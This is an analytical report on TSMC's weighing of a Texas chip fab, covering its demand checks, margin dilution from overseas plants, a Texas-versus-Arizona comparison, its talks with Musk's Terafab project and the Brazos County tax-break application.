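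Reports of the call differ on how many plants this money is funding. 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* (2026) gave nearly 25 fabs, and 台灣大紀元's *台積電全球近20座廠建置中* (2026) gave nearly 20. 张 used both numbers, 25 in the article's summary and 20 in the transcript below it. The breakdown in the transcript shows that the lower figure is right, since 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six overseas make 18 or 19, including packaging plants as well as wafer fabs.

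About 70% of the new plants are in Taiwan, where TSMC can also add capacity sooner. It is converting 5 nm tools there to make 3 nm chips, and it expects its yearly 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027. The extra 3 nm fab in Tainan that Wei announced in October should start volume production in the first half of 2028, about three years before a fab in Brazos County would.

Concerns about electricity and requests from customers give TSMC reasons not to put everything in Taiwan. In January 2026 its managers called Taiwan's power supply their first concern, according to the summary in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. S&P Global Ratings has estimated that TSMC could use almost 24% of the island's electricity by 2030, up from about 8% in 2023. On its October 2025 earnings call, TSMC (2025) said it builds plants overseas because customers want some geographic flexibility and because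 of government support.

Zhang (2026), in *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk's Terafab*, reported that major American customers had been requesting more capacity in the United States. Other accounts of the call mention the requests for capacity but not the location. Zhang's paraphrase would better explain why Wei looked beyond Taiwan, but it doesn't explain why TSMC would prefer Texas to more land in Phoenix.

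### How TSMC checks that the demand is real

A customer who fears a shortage may order more chips than it needs. After the shortage of 2021 and 2022, many chip buyers had too much stock, and TSMC's dollar revenue fell by almost 9% in 2023. The company therefore has good reason to check whether customers need all the chips they order.

TSMC's planners estimate demand from the top down, starting with the whole market, and from the bottom up, starting with each customer's product plans. They can see those plans years ahead because a chip designer has to adapt its product to a particular manufacturing process long before production. TSMC also talks to its customers' customers, chiefly the cloud companies that buy AI processors and rent out computing power. If Nvidia forecasts more sales than the cloud companies expect to buy, TSMC should be able to spot the difference.

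On the January call, Wei admitted he was very nervous about whether AI demand was real, and said careless investment would be a disaster for TSMC. He had spent months questioning the cloud companies, had looked at their finances, and was satisfied that AI was improving their business.

In October Wei said TSMC had also sent its own teams to US data centres to check how construction was going and whether the sites would have power. If data centres open late, their owners can end up with processors in storage and cut their next orders. Wei said the teams' findings were good and the cloud companies were well prepared.

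There were reasons to doubt the good news in Wei's October remarks. ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026), a Russian trade report based on The Register, cited June news that builders had started on only half of the US data centres due to open in 2026. According to StatementDog's summary, TSMC's managers had played down the power problem in January, saying that the big cloud companies had planned their electricity five or six years ahead and that TSMC's wafers were the real bottleneck. Wei did not say in October how many sites the teams had visited or how many were behind schedule, so investors have to take his word for it.

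These visits are also of little use for judging a Texas fab, because a data centre under construction in 2026 will need processors in 2027 or 2028, not in 2031. To judge demand over the next decade, TSMC has to rely on customers' plans and its own judgement. Its checks are not independent, because chip designers and cloud companies all depend on the same AI spending. If lenders stopped financing data centres, both groups' forecasts would be too high at the same time. Laura Chen, an analyst on the October call, asked about this kind of mismatch and listed recent funding problems among the possible causes.

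### What overseas plants do to the margin

TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, was 66.4% in the third quarter. Its overseas plants cost more to run than those in Taiwan, so each additional wafer sold from them lowers the company's average margin, an effect called margin dilution.

According to 张's transcript, TSMC now expects overseas plants to lower its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026, and by 3 to 4 points over the next few years as more American fabs start production. The 2026 figure is slightly better than the 2 to 3 points TSMC forecast a year earlier for the early stages of its overseas expansion. The company credits the improvement to its larger overall scale and cost reductions.

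TSMC's revenue was $122.4 billion in 2025, and 44% growth would bring it to about $176 billion in 2026. At that revenue, dilution of 2 points costs roughly $3.5 billion a year in gross profit, and 3 to 4 points would cost $5.3 billion to $7.1 billion. At 4 points, the lost profit would equal the price of the proposed Brazos County fab in a little over three years.

An invented example shows why the dilution can grow even while overseas plants become more efficient. Suppose TSMC earns a gross margin of 68% in Taiwan and 48% overseas, and the overseas plants bring in a tenth of its revenue. The average is then 66%, which is 2 points below Taiwan's. If the overseas share doubles to a fifth, the average falls to 64%, even though no plant has become more expensive to run. (TSMC does not publish a gross margin for each country.)

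This is a real loss only if TSMC could otherwise make the chips in Taiwan. In the example, the overseas plants earn $8.5 billion in gross profit on $17.6 billion of sales, a tenth of 2026 revenue. The same sales from Taiwan would earn $12 billion, so TSMC gives up $3.5 billion by making the chips abroad. But if Taiwan had no room for the work and the orders would otherwise go to Samsung, making the chips abroad would add $8.5 billion to TSMC's gross profit, even though it lowered the company's margin.

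TSMC can also afford some margin dilution. Its long-term target is a gross margin of 56% or more, and it forecasts 65% to 67% for the fourth quarter of 2026, so losing 4 points would still leave it well above the target. However, the forecast of 3 to 4 points of dilution covers the next few years and probably leaves out a Texas fab that would open in 2031. A new American site would begin its own expensive early years just as some of the Arizona fabs were becoming cheaper to run.

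### What TSMC learned in Arizona

In January 2023 Huang told analysts that a fab's buildings and facilities could cost four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan because of labour, permits, safety rules, inflation and the cost of learning to work in a new country. The premium on a whole fab is much smaller, because tools account for most of the money and cost about the same everywhere. If Huang's ratio held for the $8.6 billion of non-tool spending in the Brazos County filing, the same project would cost about $16 billion in Taiwan, and Texas would be 40% to 44% more expensive.

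Estimates of the extra cost per chip are lower still. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights estimated in 2025 that processing a wafer in Arizona costs less than 10% more than in Taiwan, because machines do most of the work and labour is a small part of the cost. Lisa Su of AMD put the extra price of Arizona chips at between 5% and 20%. These figures look mild next to the margin dilution, but a new fab has relatively few wafers over which to spread the cost of its buildings and tools, so Hutcheson's estimate is a better guide to a mature campus than to a first fab in a new state.

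TSMC also learned how long a new site can take to start production. It began construction in Phoenix in April 2021 and reached volume production about three and a half years later. The fab builder Exyte has put the typical construction time at 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. At National Taiwan University in January 2025, Wei said that every step in Arizona needed a permit and that the work took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. TSMC paid $35 million to help write 18,000 local rules because none existed for such a plant.

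TSMC can build another Phoenix fab under those rules, but in Texas it would have to deal with new officials. Building there might be easier because Texas counties have no general zoning powers, but a fab would still need environmental permits and a lot of new infrastructure.

Staffing caused the best-known delay. When TSMC postponed its first Arizona fab in July 2023, it said it could not find enough workers skilled enough to install the tools, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. Local construction unions objected and reached an agreement with the company that December. *Rebuilding the American edge* (Cheng, 2026) describes the Phoenix project as an attempt to restore technical expertise that the United States lost long ago.

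Wei said in his university talk that Arizona had so few suitable construction workers that about half of those on the project came from Texas, and TSMC had to pay for their moves and housing. In Texas, it could hire many of them closer to home. That would help with construction, but not with finding the process engineers who run a fab afterwards.

The results since then have been good. Rick Cassidy, then head of TSMC's American business, said in October 2024 that the yield in Phoenix was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. Apple's Tim Cook said at the December groundbreaking that more than 100 million Apple chips would have been made there by the end of 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*). TSMC can clearly run an advanced fab in the United States, but it paid heavily to set one up and would have to pay some of that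 cost again in Texas.

### Texas and Arizona compared

The table uses Brazos County for figures that depend on the exact location. ERCOT runs the grid for most of Texas, and Arizona Public Service is TSMC's electric utility in Phoenix.

| | Phoenix, Arizona | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 2,000 acres, mostly taken up by existing plans | Just over 3,200 acres in the Brazos County application |
| Record electricity demand | About 8.6 GW in 2025 (Arizona Public Service) | About 85.5 GW in 2023 (ERCOT) |
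| Industrial electricity price | About 8 cents per kWh | About 6 cents per kWh |
| Yearly rainfall | About 7 inches | About 40 inches |
| Large engineering school | Arizona State, over 30,000 students | Texas A&M, over 20,000 students |
| Other chipmakers with fabs | Intel, NXP, Microchip | Samsung, Texas Instruments, NXP, SkyWater |
| Next steps in production | Amkor's $7 billion packaging plant, under construction | AI server plants of Foxconn in Houston and Wistron in Fort Worth |

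Deutscher cites Reuters as reporting a total of 12 plants on the Phoenix campus, and CNBC as reporting that at least two of them are packaging plants. TSMC's second Phoenix plot leaves little room for more, so the company would probably need new land for a thirteenth plant, whether in Arizona or Texas. Sites large enough for several fabs are harder to find than to pay for. The second Phoenix plot cost less than 1% of the budget for the proposed Brazos County fab.

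TSMC has put the electricity use of its first Arizona fab at 2.85 gigawatt-hours a day, an average of 119 megawatts and about as much as 100,000 homes use. Twelve plants at the same rate would need 1.4 gigawatts, which is 17% of the record demand on Arizona Public Service's system but less than 2% of ERCOT's record. The estimate is rough, since packaging plants use less power and newer fabs often use more, but it suggests that TSMC could become an awkwardly large customer for one Arizona utility.

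Texas has much more generation than Arizona, but also many more companies waiting to connect. By the end of 2025, large users had asked ERCOT for more than 200 gigawatts of new connections, mostly for data centres. Many of those projects will never be built, but TSMC would still have to compete with the serious ones for power lines and transformers. The lower price of electricity matters less than it seems to, since a difference of 2 cents per kilowatt-hour would save a fab the size of TSMC's first in Arizona about $21 million a year.

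Power reliability matters far more, and Texas has a worse record on it than Arizona. Samsung had to shut its Austin fab during the February 2021 freeze and needed about six weeks to return to normal. The shutdown affected 71,000 wafers and cost the company 300 billion to 400 billion won, or roughly $270 million to $360 million. NXP and Infineon also had to stop production in the city. ERCOT has few connections to neighbouring grids, so it could import little power when its own plants froze.

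Texas has since ordered power companies to protect their equipment against cold and has added a great deal of solar and battery capacity. ERCOT got through the cold spells of January 2024 and February 2025 without ordering blackouts. But a 2025 state law allows ERCOT to cut off new users of 75 megawatts or more in an emergency, though it exempts critical industrial loads. TSMC would want to be sure that the exemption covered its fab.

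The journalist Tim Culpan reported that TSMC's Phoenix fab also stopped production for several hours in September 2025, and lost thousands of wafers, after a power failure at a plant run by Linde, which supplies its gases. The risk of such stoppages is the clearest operating argument for a second location. A freeze in Texas and a heatwave in Arizona are unlikely to happen at once, so TSMC could keep some American production going through either. This backup would only work for products that customers had qualified at both sites.

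Texas gets much more rain than Arizona, though rainfall is a poor measure of how much water a fab can use. TSMC's first Arizona fab needs about 4.7 million gallons a day. The company recycles around 65% of its water there and is building a treatment plant that should raise the share to about 90%. It will still depend on a city that takes part of its water from the Colorado River. Shortage rules cut Arizona's allotment from the river by 18% in 2026.

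Texas also faces a water shortage. The state's 2022 water plan projected that existing supplies would fall by 18% between 2020 and 2070 while demand rose by 9%. The risk to a fab depends largely on its county and on whether it draws from a river or an aquifer. Recycling reduces a fab's water needs in both states, so water seems more likely to cause local opposition than to determine TSMC's choice between them.

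The need for workers is probably the best argument for Texas. TSMC expects to employ 18,000 people in Phoenix when all 12 plants are open, or about 1,500 per plant. It had only about 3,000 in 2025, and Intel is hiring from the same pool for its large campus in nearby Chandler. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2023 that the US industry would be 67,000 workers short by 2030, so TSMC cannot count on filling every job with people from other states.

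A Texas site would give TSMC access to another labour market, with an established chip industry and, in Brazos County, a very large engineering school. But TSMC would also have to outbid more employers for workers. Samsung is recruiting for its advanced fab in Taylor, less than 100 miles from Brazos County, and Texas Instruments is expanding north of Dallas.

Phoenix is ahead of Texas on suppliers, because many moved there to serve TSMC and Intel. But the local chemical industry was at first so limited that TSMC shipped sulphuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and trucked it to Arizona, which Wei said was cheaper than buying it in the United States. Texas has a huge chemical industry, although ordinary industrial acid is not pure enough for chips. It also has suppliers that already serve Samsung, and a GlobalWafers plant in Sherman that makes blank silicon wafers.

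Nearness to customers is probably not an important reason. Wafers are light and valuable, so flying them an extra thousand miles costs very little. AMD, Apple and Tesla have engineers in Austin, which would make meetings easier, and finished processors would be close to the server factories in Houston and Fort Worth. But the chips would need packaging first, and if the nearest suitable plant were in Phoenix, they would have to travel there and back.

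Texas has the advantage in land, grid size and access to new workers, while Phoenix has trained staff, suppliers, packaging facilities under construction and an operating campus. None of these differences would force TSMC to build outside Arizona, so tax breaks could plausibly be the deciding factor.

### The costs of splitting production

A second site would work against TSMC's plan for reducing the margin dilution. On the October call Huang said the company would use the growing scale of its Arizona operations to improve costs. Fabs on one campus can share water treatment, gas supply, laboratories and spare parts, and engineers can walk to the next building when a machine there has a problem. TSMC runs several large sites in Taiwan, but they are much closer together than Phoenix and Brazos County, which are roughly 1,000 miles apart. Hsinchu and Kaohsiung are about 170 miles apart and connected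 by high-speed rail.

The benefits of scale shrink as a campus grows. A second fab can use a gas plant built for the first, but a thirteenth will probably need a new one. If TSMC eventually put five or six fabs in Texas, it could get most of the same savings there. A single Texas fab would be hard to justify on cost, and the 3,200 acres in the application suggest that TSMC is considering more than one.

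Suppliers face the same problem. A chemical company that has just paid for a factory near Phoenix may not want to build another for one customer with one fab, and if it does, it will charge for the risk. Huang said only that TSMC would work closely with suppliers and customers to manage the effect of overseas costs. For customers, that could mean higher prices. Texas would be easier than Arizona was in 2021 because Samsung's suppliers are already in the area, but some of them would need TSMC to approve their materials, which takes time.

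Experienced engineers are harder to divide between sites than money. Around 2030, TSMC plans to be starting several fabs in Arizona while introducing new nodes in Taiwan. If Texas followed in 2031, it would need the same kind of specialists there. TSMC relied on Taiwanese staff to start production in Phoenix. The high yield at the first Arizona fab shows that the company can transfer its methods, but it was starting only one fab at a time. Engineers trained in Phoenix could help in Texas by 2031 if they were not still needed in Arizona.

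The largest financial risk is that AI spending falls and the fab stands idle. TSMC depreciates its tools over about five years and its buildings over up to 20. Based on the figures in the Brazos County filing, depreciation would be about $2.8 billion a year for the tools and $430 million for everything else. A finished but idle fab would cost about $3.2 billion a year before staff and electricity. That equals 1.8 percentage points of gross margin on 2026 revenue, almost as much as the dilution from all of TSMC's overseas plants that year.

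Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, shows the risk of building before customers commit. Samsung announced the fab in 2021 and planned to open it in 2024, but slowed the work because it lacked customers. The plant had no major customer until Samsung announced a $16.5 billion contract with Tesla in July 2025. TSMC is in a much better position because it has more orders than it can fill, but Samsung also expected strong demand when it chose the site.

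TSMC can limit the risk by postponing the tools, which account for most of that yearly cost. It has changed its plans before in Kaohsiung, where in 2021 it intended to build a fab for 7 nm and 28 nm chips. It put the 7 nm part on hold when demand for phones and computers weakened, then switched the site to 2 nm in 2023. The land and early work were still useful because TSMC needed another fab, though for a different generation of chips.

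Wei's main answer to fears of overbuilding is that TSMC risks losing business if it has too little capacity. He told analysts that TSMC had no intention of leaving business for others to take. Changing foundries takes years, so a customer that goes to Samsung or Intel for lack of capacity may stay there through several generations of chips. TSMC could also avoid that loss by building more in Taiwan or Phoenix. The argument favours Texas only if customers insist on American production and TSMC cannot find the workers or power in Phoenix to provide it quickly enough.

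## What is Terafab, and could TSMC make chips there?

Terafab is a chip manufacturing complex that SpaceX and Tesla plan in Grimes County, Texas, to make AI chips for Elon Musk's companies. TSMC is discussing whether it could use some of the capacity, which might let it make chips in Texas sooner than building its own site would. The main obstacle is who would run the fab. In October Musk said his companies would, and eight days later TSMC's C.C. Wei said TSMC had to. TSMC could lease part of the complex and run its own production lines there without either man changing his position, but the two sides have not announced a deal.

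### The plan and its size

Governor Greg Abbott announced the project on 6 August 2026. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026), the first phase is an investment of more than $16.8 billion and will create 3,000 jobs, and Texas has offered SpaceX a $30 million grant. The plans are for 100 million square feet of space, or about 3.6 square miles. Musk wants to make and package both logic chips (processors) and memory there. Few chipmakers do all of this. TSMC makes logic chips, for example, and SK hynix makes memory. A single site could shorten the time between designing a chip and testing it, but Musk's companies would have to learn several difficult businesses at once.

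Tesla needs chips for its cars and its Optimus humanoid robots. SpaceX wants to put AI data centres in orbit, where chips must withstand radiation. S&P Global reports that Terafab would have a separate facility for each type of chip. Musk has said the world's chipmakers could supply only a small part of what his companies will need. He also fears that chips from Taiwan may one day stop reaching the United States, as 三立新聞網 reported in September. A TSMC fab in Texas would ease that fear, but it would solve the shortage only if TSMC reserved much of its output for Musk.

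SpaceX aims to produce one terawatt of computing hardware a year, measured by the electricity the chips would draw. That is nearly 12 times the record demand on the main Texas grid. If each processor draws about one kilowatt, the goal amounts to a billion processors a year. The first phase could supply only a small fraction of that, since at $16.8 billion it is smaller than the $22.6 billion budget for TSMC's possible fab in neighbouring Brazos County.

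The published cost has changed several times. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, traces it from about $20 billion in March 2026 to $25 billion in April. In May, the application to Grimes County gave $55 billion for the initial build-out and $119 billion in total. County commissioners approved a tax abatement 4–1 in June, according to *SpaceX's Proposed $55 Billion Terafab Project Moves Forward in Texas*, in Texas Border Business. The governor's figure in August was $16.8 billion, less than a third of the $55 billion. That figure may cover only part of the initial build-out rather than reflect a cut to Musk's plan, since Strategic Partnerships, a consulting firm, reported that two school districts had backed eight separate tax agreements for Terafab in July.

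Tesla started work on a research fab at its Texas car factory in April, according to ifeng's *马斯克拟与台积电重谈Terafab合作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Musk has said the team plans to finish its first test chip in May or June 2027 and hopes to reach volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028, a schedule he called very aggressive. If Terafab took as long as TSMC's second Arizona fab to go from finished building to volume production (at least fourteen months), its building would need to be finished by autumn 2027 to meet this schedule.

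### What SpaceX, Tesla and Intel have agreed

SpaceX described the project in the Form S-1 it filed before selling shares to the public. According to passages quoted by Electrek (2026), an electric-vehicle news site, SpaceX and Tesla had agreed on "a general framework for the future development of Terafab" but still had to negotiate the specific projects, timelines, milestones and capital spending. Neither Tesla nor Intel was obliged to stay in the project.

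Companies list every serious risk in such a document, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings alone are not evidence that Terafab is in trouble. The missing terms matter more, because SpaceX and Tesla have different shareholders and would have to divide the cost, ownership and chips. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Musk would hold about 82.4% of the company's votes after the share sale. He could therefore commit SpaceX to a deal with TSMC almost alone, but he has no such majority at Tesla.

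SpaceX can afford the first phase. Its $100 billion in cash and marketable securities, reported in Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026), was close to TSMC's $110 billion. But SpaceX was still losing money, and it also has to pay for rockets, satellites and its AI business. The full $119 billion plan would cost more than its entire reserve, so a partner with money as well as experience would be valuable.

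Intel joined Terafab in April. SpaceX said in its filing that it expected Intel to contribute expertise in chip design, manufacturing and advanced packaging, Zhang reports. Musk told Tesla analysts that Intel's next process, 14A, would probably be fairly mature by the time Terafab scaled up, according to Blockport's *SpaceX S-1 Says Terafab May Make GPUs as AI Demand Rises*. TechNews' *聘英特爾 18 年資歷經理人任總監，Elon Musk 千億美元 Terafab 計畫展開* (2026) reports that Terafab has hired Gary Jiang, who spent nearly 18 years at Intel, as a director. But the filing did not name the teams or partners that would run the production lines.

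SpaceX also said it expected to keep buying a significant portion of its computing hardware from other companies, as Tom's Hardware noted. TSMC will probably make many of the chips in that hardware whether or not it joins Terafab.

### From "no shortcuts" to talks

On TSMC's 16 April earnings call, a JPMorgan analyst asked Wei about Terafab and about winning back Tesla, which had also placed orders with Samsung. Wei replied that Tesla was still a customer. He said repeatedly that there were "no shortcuts" to building a fab, and that success in the foundry business depended on technology leadership, manufacturing excellence and customer trust. At TSMC's shareholder meeting in June, he said his only conclusion about Musk's plan was to wish him well, according to ETTV America's *台積電幫蓋Terafab？* (2026).

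On 3 October the journalist Tim Culpan reported that TSMC was considering working with Terafab. Newtalk's *傳台積電攜手馬斯克赴德州建廠* (2026) described the idea as TSMC helping to run a fab for Terafab, while TMTPost's *马斯克回应台积电或参与Terafab项目* (2026) described it as Terafab becoming a major customer of TSMC's own future Texas fab. Musk replied on X, "Just discussions, but something may come of it." TSMC did not comment, according to *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration* (Shilov, 2026).

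The semiconductor analyst Lu Hsing-chih, whom Newtalk quoted the next day, thought that if TSMC paid for the plant and supplied the technology, it would be a TSMC fab even if it was called Terafab. SpaceX and Tesla would be ordinary customers, and Musk could not walk in whenever he liked. Lu added that Musk seemed to have given up on building a fab alone, and wondered whether he had announced Terafab partly to pressure TSMC.

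Musk contradicted part of this on 7 October. He wrote on X, "No, we will build and run the fab," in a reply quoted in Webindia123's *Elon Musk rules out wider TSMC role in Texas Terafab* (2026). He added that TSMC might sublease part of Terafab if it wanted to, but nothing more.

*TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab* (Chen, 2026) reports that Wei confirmed the talks on 15 October, the first time TSMC had done so publicly. He said TSMC was talking to a customer that wanted to build Terafab and was discussing whether TSMC could use the capacity. He left the ownership and the form of cooperation open, but Zhang quotes him as saying that "the fab has to be run by TSMC".

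In early November DigiTimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported that Musk was reconsidering. According to ifeng's summary, DigiTimes' supply-chain sources said the two sides might reopen negotiations and discuss joint investment and packaging, and that TSMC could take the main responsibility for building and running the fab. The two sides had not settled ownership, how much each would invest or how to divide the work. In *Musk könnte TSMC laut Digitimes doch die Terafab betreiben lassen*, Seyfferth (2026) took the report as a sign that Musk was retreating from his hard line.

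This evidence is thin because it comes from suppliers, as does the unsupported $265 billion figure for a Texas hub. It would make sense for Musk to change his mind, because his companies lack experience running an advanced fab, but he has not publicly withdrawn his statement of 7 October.

### Four possible arrangements

The two sides have not published terms for any arrangement, so the payment and chip entries in this table are the most likely terms, based on what Musk and Wei have said and how TSMC works elsewhere.

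| Arrangement | Who pays | Who controls the process | Who gets the chips | Fits Wei's condition? | Fits Musk's condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC leases part of Terafab | Musk's companies for the building; TSMC for rent and tools | TSMC, on its own lines | Open to negotiation | Yes | Yes |
| TSMC runs a fab that Musk's companies own | Mostly Musk's companies | TSMC | Mostly Musk's companies | Yes | No |
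| TSMC supplies Musk's companies from its own Texas fab | TSMC, perhaps with money from SpaceX | TSMC | Musk's companies and other TSMC customers | Yes | Yes, if they still run Terafab |
| No deal | Musk's companies pay for Terafab | Musk's companies, probably with Intel | Musk's companies | Yes, since TSMC is not involved | Yes |

A lease is the only arrangement for TSMC to make chips inside Terafab that is consistent with what both Musk and Wei have said. Their statements are compatible if Musk meant the whole complex and Wei meant only the lines that TSMC would use. A lease would appeal to TSMC because it would lower upfront costs, since a landlord could pay for the building and charge rent. TSMC would presumably still have to buy its own tools, which cost more than the building.

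A lease might also save time if Musk's contractors finished a suitable building before TSMC could finish its own. But a fab is much harder to adapt than an office or a warehouse, because the tools determine where the pipes run and how much the floor can vibrate, so TSMC would want to design its part from the start. It would also depend on its landlord for electricity, pure water and gases, unless it built its own supplies. TSMC has long leased land from Taiwan's science parks, but those landlords are public bodies that do not compete with it.

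The two sides would also have to agree on who gets the chips. According to Shilov, Terafab would supply only Tesla, SpaceX and xAI, the AI developer that SpaceX acquired in February. If Musk applied that rule to TSMC's part of the complex, the lease would not directly help TSMC's other large American customers, such as Nvidia and Apple.

Running a fab that Musk's companies own would cost TSMC even less, and those companies would bear most of the loss if AI spending fell and the plant stood idle. In return, TSMC would probably earn only a fee or a share of the profit. But Musk would have to drop his demand to run the fab, which DigiTimes' sources suggest he might do.

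ETTV America described a different joint venture, which SpaceX would lead as majority owner, while TSMC would hold a minority stake and supply its process technology. It called this arrangement extremely rare. The arrangement would break Wei's condition unless the contract let TSMC run the fab. In Japan and Germany, by contrast, TSMC holds the majority and runs the plants, while customers such as Sony and Bosch own smaller stakes. Webindia123 mentions a similar proposal for Texas, in which TSMC would own and run the plant and SpaceX would invest in it and buy the chips. Musk has ruled that out at Terafab, but it could work at a site TSMC owned.

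A contract for chips from TSMC's own fab in Texas would be the simplest deal. Musk's companies would get chips made in the United States and could still build Terafab, and TSMC would run its fab as usual. But this deal would help Musk less with the shortage. Wei said in April that TSMC does not "play favorites among our customers", so Musk's companies would have to compete with Nvidia and Apple for capacity unless they paid to reserve some. They would also have to wait until 2031 for the Brazos County fab to start production.

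If the talks fail, TSMC will lose little at first, because it already has more orders than it can fill. Terafab would still have Intel, and Musk could turn to Samsung. The Terafab team had already asked Samsung for support by April, according to a Bloomberg report cited by iNews24's *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"* (2026). Over time, large orders from Musk could help Intel become a stronger foundry rival, which gives TSMC a reason to keep talking even if it doubts that Terafab will succeed.

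### Why both sides want to run the fab

Wei gave no reason for his condition in the answer reported from the October call. iNews24, a South Korean news site, notes that he did not mention the risk of losing technology or know-how. The reasons below come from commentators or follow from how a fab works.

Trade secrets are the most common explanation. An advanced chip goes through more than a thousand steps, each with its own settings for temperature, gas flow and timing. Much of this is secret, and engineers could learn a lot of it by working in the fab or reading its machine data. iNews24 reports an industry view that Musk wants to be deeply involved in tools and processes, and that chipmakers fear teaching a customer who may later compete with them. That is a reasonable reading of Wei's position, since he had already called Tesla a competitor in April.

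TSMC also has to protect its customers' secrets. If it made Nvidia's processors in a building owned by SpaceX, Nvidia would want to be sure nobody from SpaceX could see the designs or the production schedule. Wei has not raised this point about Terafab, but in April he listed customer trust among the things a foundry needs.

Small mistakes matter a great deal in a process this long. If chips go through 1,000 steps and 99.99% survive each one, about 90% will work at the end. If only 99.98% survive each step, about 82% will work. TSMC therefore has good reason to control changes to its machines closely, and its customers may have to test their products again after a major change.

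Musk, by contrast, wants Terafab to start with standard tools, modify them to process more wafers, and build its own where production gets stuck. Speaking by video to a Tesla fan event in Austin on 10 October, he said he had visited TSMC's and Samsung's fabs and that they did not use custom equipment, iNews24 reports. He has also boasted that he would be able to eat and smoke in his fab. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk* joked that Wei's condition ruled out burgers and cigars in the cleanroom.

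If every tool in the Brazos County plan processed 20% more wafers an hour, TSMC could make the same number of chips with one-sixth fewer tools and save about $2.3 billion of its $14 billion tool budget. Faster tools would also help because toolmakers cannot keep up with orders. But speeding up a few machines would achieve little if the others stayed slow, and toolmakers and chipmakers have already spent decades trying to raise output without damaging the wafers. Tesla's experience in building car factories is weak evidence that it can do better.

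TSMC is unlikely to let Musk's engineers modify tools on any line it runs for other customers, because their experiments could ruin those customers' chips. Musk could try his ideas at lower risk in a fab that served only his own companies, since only they would suffer if the yield fell. Separate buildings would solve much of this problem, which is another argument for a lease.

Intel's presence would make separation more important, because TSMC and Intel are rival manufacturers and neither would want the other's engineers near its production lines. They could work in different buildings with different staff, but Musk's own engineers might deal with both. This concern is inferred from the companies' rivalry, as Wei did not mention Intel in his reported answer about Terafab. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in October that Intel would continue to work with Terafab, according to iNews24.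 If TSMC joined, Musk would therefore have to accommodate both companies or risk losing one.

### The Texas evaluation without Terafab

TSMC's search for a site in Texas does not depend on the Terafab talks. Newspapers were reporting plans for a separate TSMC campus before Culpan's story about Terafab, and Wei attributed the search to requests from customers, who include many companies besides Musk's. News of TSMC's application for Brazos County came three weeks after DigiTimes reported that Musk might offer better terms. At the very least, TSMC was keeping open the option of its own site while it talked to him.

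The two projects could still affect each other. If TSMC leased a large part of Terafab, it might build its own fab later or make it smaller. If Musk abandoned Terafab, TSMC would lose a possible shortcut but would face less competition for construction workers, engineers and power connections in the area. In August Tom Johnson, head of the regional development group Greater Brazos Partnership, said the region was ready to provide the workforce and infrastructure for projects of Terafab's scale. If both companies go ahead, the region will have to supply two such projects at about the same time.

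## Which Texas sites have appeared in public filings?

The only known Texas filing in TSMC's name is the Brazos County application of November 2026. It lists a budget of $22.6 billion, about the price of one leading-edge fab, and covers enough land for many more. Development documents from Sherman, north of Dallas, describe two fabs costing $45 billion but do not name the manufacturer. Even if TSMC is behind both proposals, they total only about a quarter of the $265 billion that the Economic Daily News said a Texas hub might exceed.

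### The Brazos County application

The applicant is TSMC Arizona Corporation, the subsidiary that runs the Phoenix campus. It applied on 23 November, according to 黃, and the county announced the next day that the Comptroller had recommended the project. One day is very little time to review a plan of this size, so state officials had probably seen a version of it earlier, or 23 November may be the day it became public. TSMC had a specific site and a budget within six weeks of Wei's remarks on 15 October, so its search was probably further along than his short answer suggested.

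Cedar News reports that the site is north of Koppe Bridge Road and west of I&GN Road. It lies just outside College Station, home of Texas A&M University, in what Texas law calls the city's extraterritorial jurisdiction, according to KXXV's *TSMC seeks school tax break for proposed College Station semiconductor campus* (2026). The city has some control over how owners divide land there but does not collect property tax from them. The site is also inside the College Station school district, so the district's board has a say in the tax break.

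GeekRadar's *Why a Texas school district has a say* (2026) gives the area as about 3,232 acres. This is about 1,308 hectares, which matches the 1,300 hectares given in HardverFokusz.hu's *22,6 milliárd dolláros gyárat tervez a TSMC Texasban* (2026).

The table combines 黃's account of the application with the one in 短新聞's *德州成晶片新重鎮* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Total investment | $22.6 billion |
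| Tools and equipment | About $14 billion, mostly in 2030 |
| Buildings and other property | About $8.6 billion |
| Products | Logic chips for AI, high-performance computing and mobile devices |
| Process node | 2 nm or more advanced |
| Permanent jobs | 2,099 by 2030 |
| Average pay | About $133,000 a year |
| Construction | From 2027 |
| Commercial production | From 2031 |

TSMC would spend relatively little in the early years. If it spread the $8.6 billion evenly over 2027 to 2031, it would pay about $1.7 billion a year, less than 3% of its 2026 capital budget. The $14 billion for tools is the larger decision, and TSMC would have to place many of those orders well before 2030 because toolmakers need long notice.

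The plan includes a mask shop inside the fab, according to Downing. A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip. A printing machine projects the pattern onto the wafer, usually at a quarter of its original size. An advanced chip has dozens of patterned layers, so each new design needs dozens of masks. Machines print the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet light, which glass absorbs, so the masks for those layers are mirrors instead of transparent plates.

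Technicians in a mask shop draw the patterns with electron beams, then inspect the plates and repair defects. The work must be extremely accurate, because the machine would copy a flaw in the mask onto every chip. Masks also pick up dirt and damage in use. TSMC could fly new ones in from Taiwan, but an on-site shop would let its engineers check or replace a suspect mask with a shorter halt in production.

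The application covers front-end fabs, which build circuits on whole wafers before the wafers are cut into chips. None of the published accounts mentions a packaging plant, so unless TSMC added one later, the chips would need packaging elsewhere.

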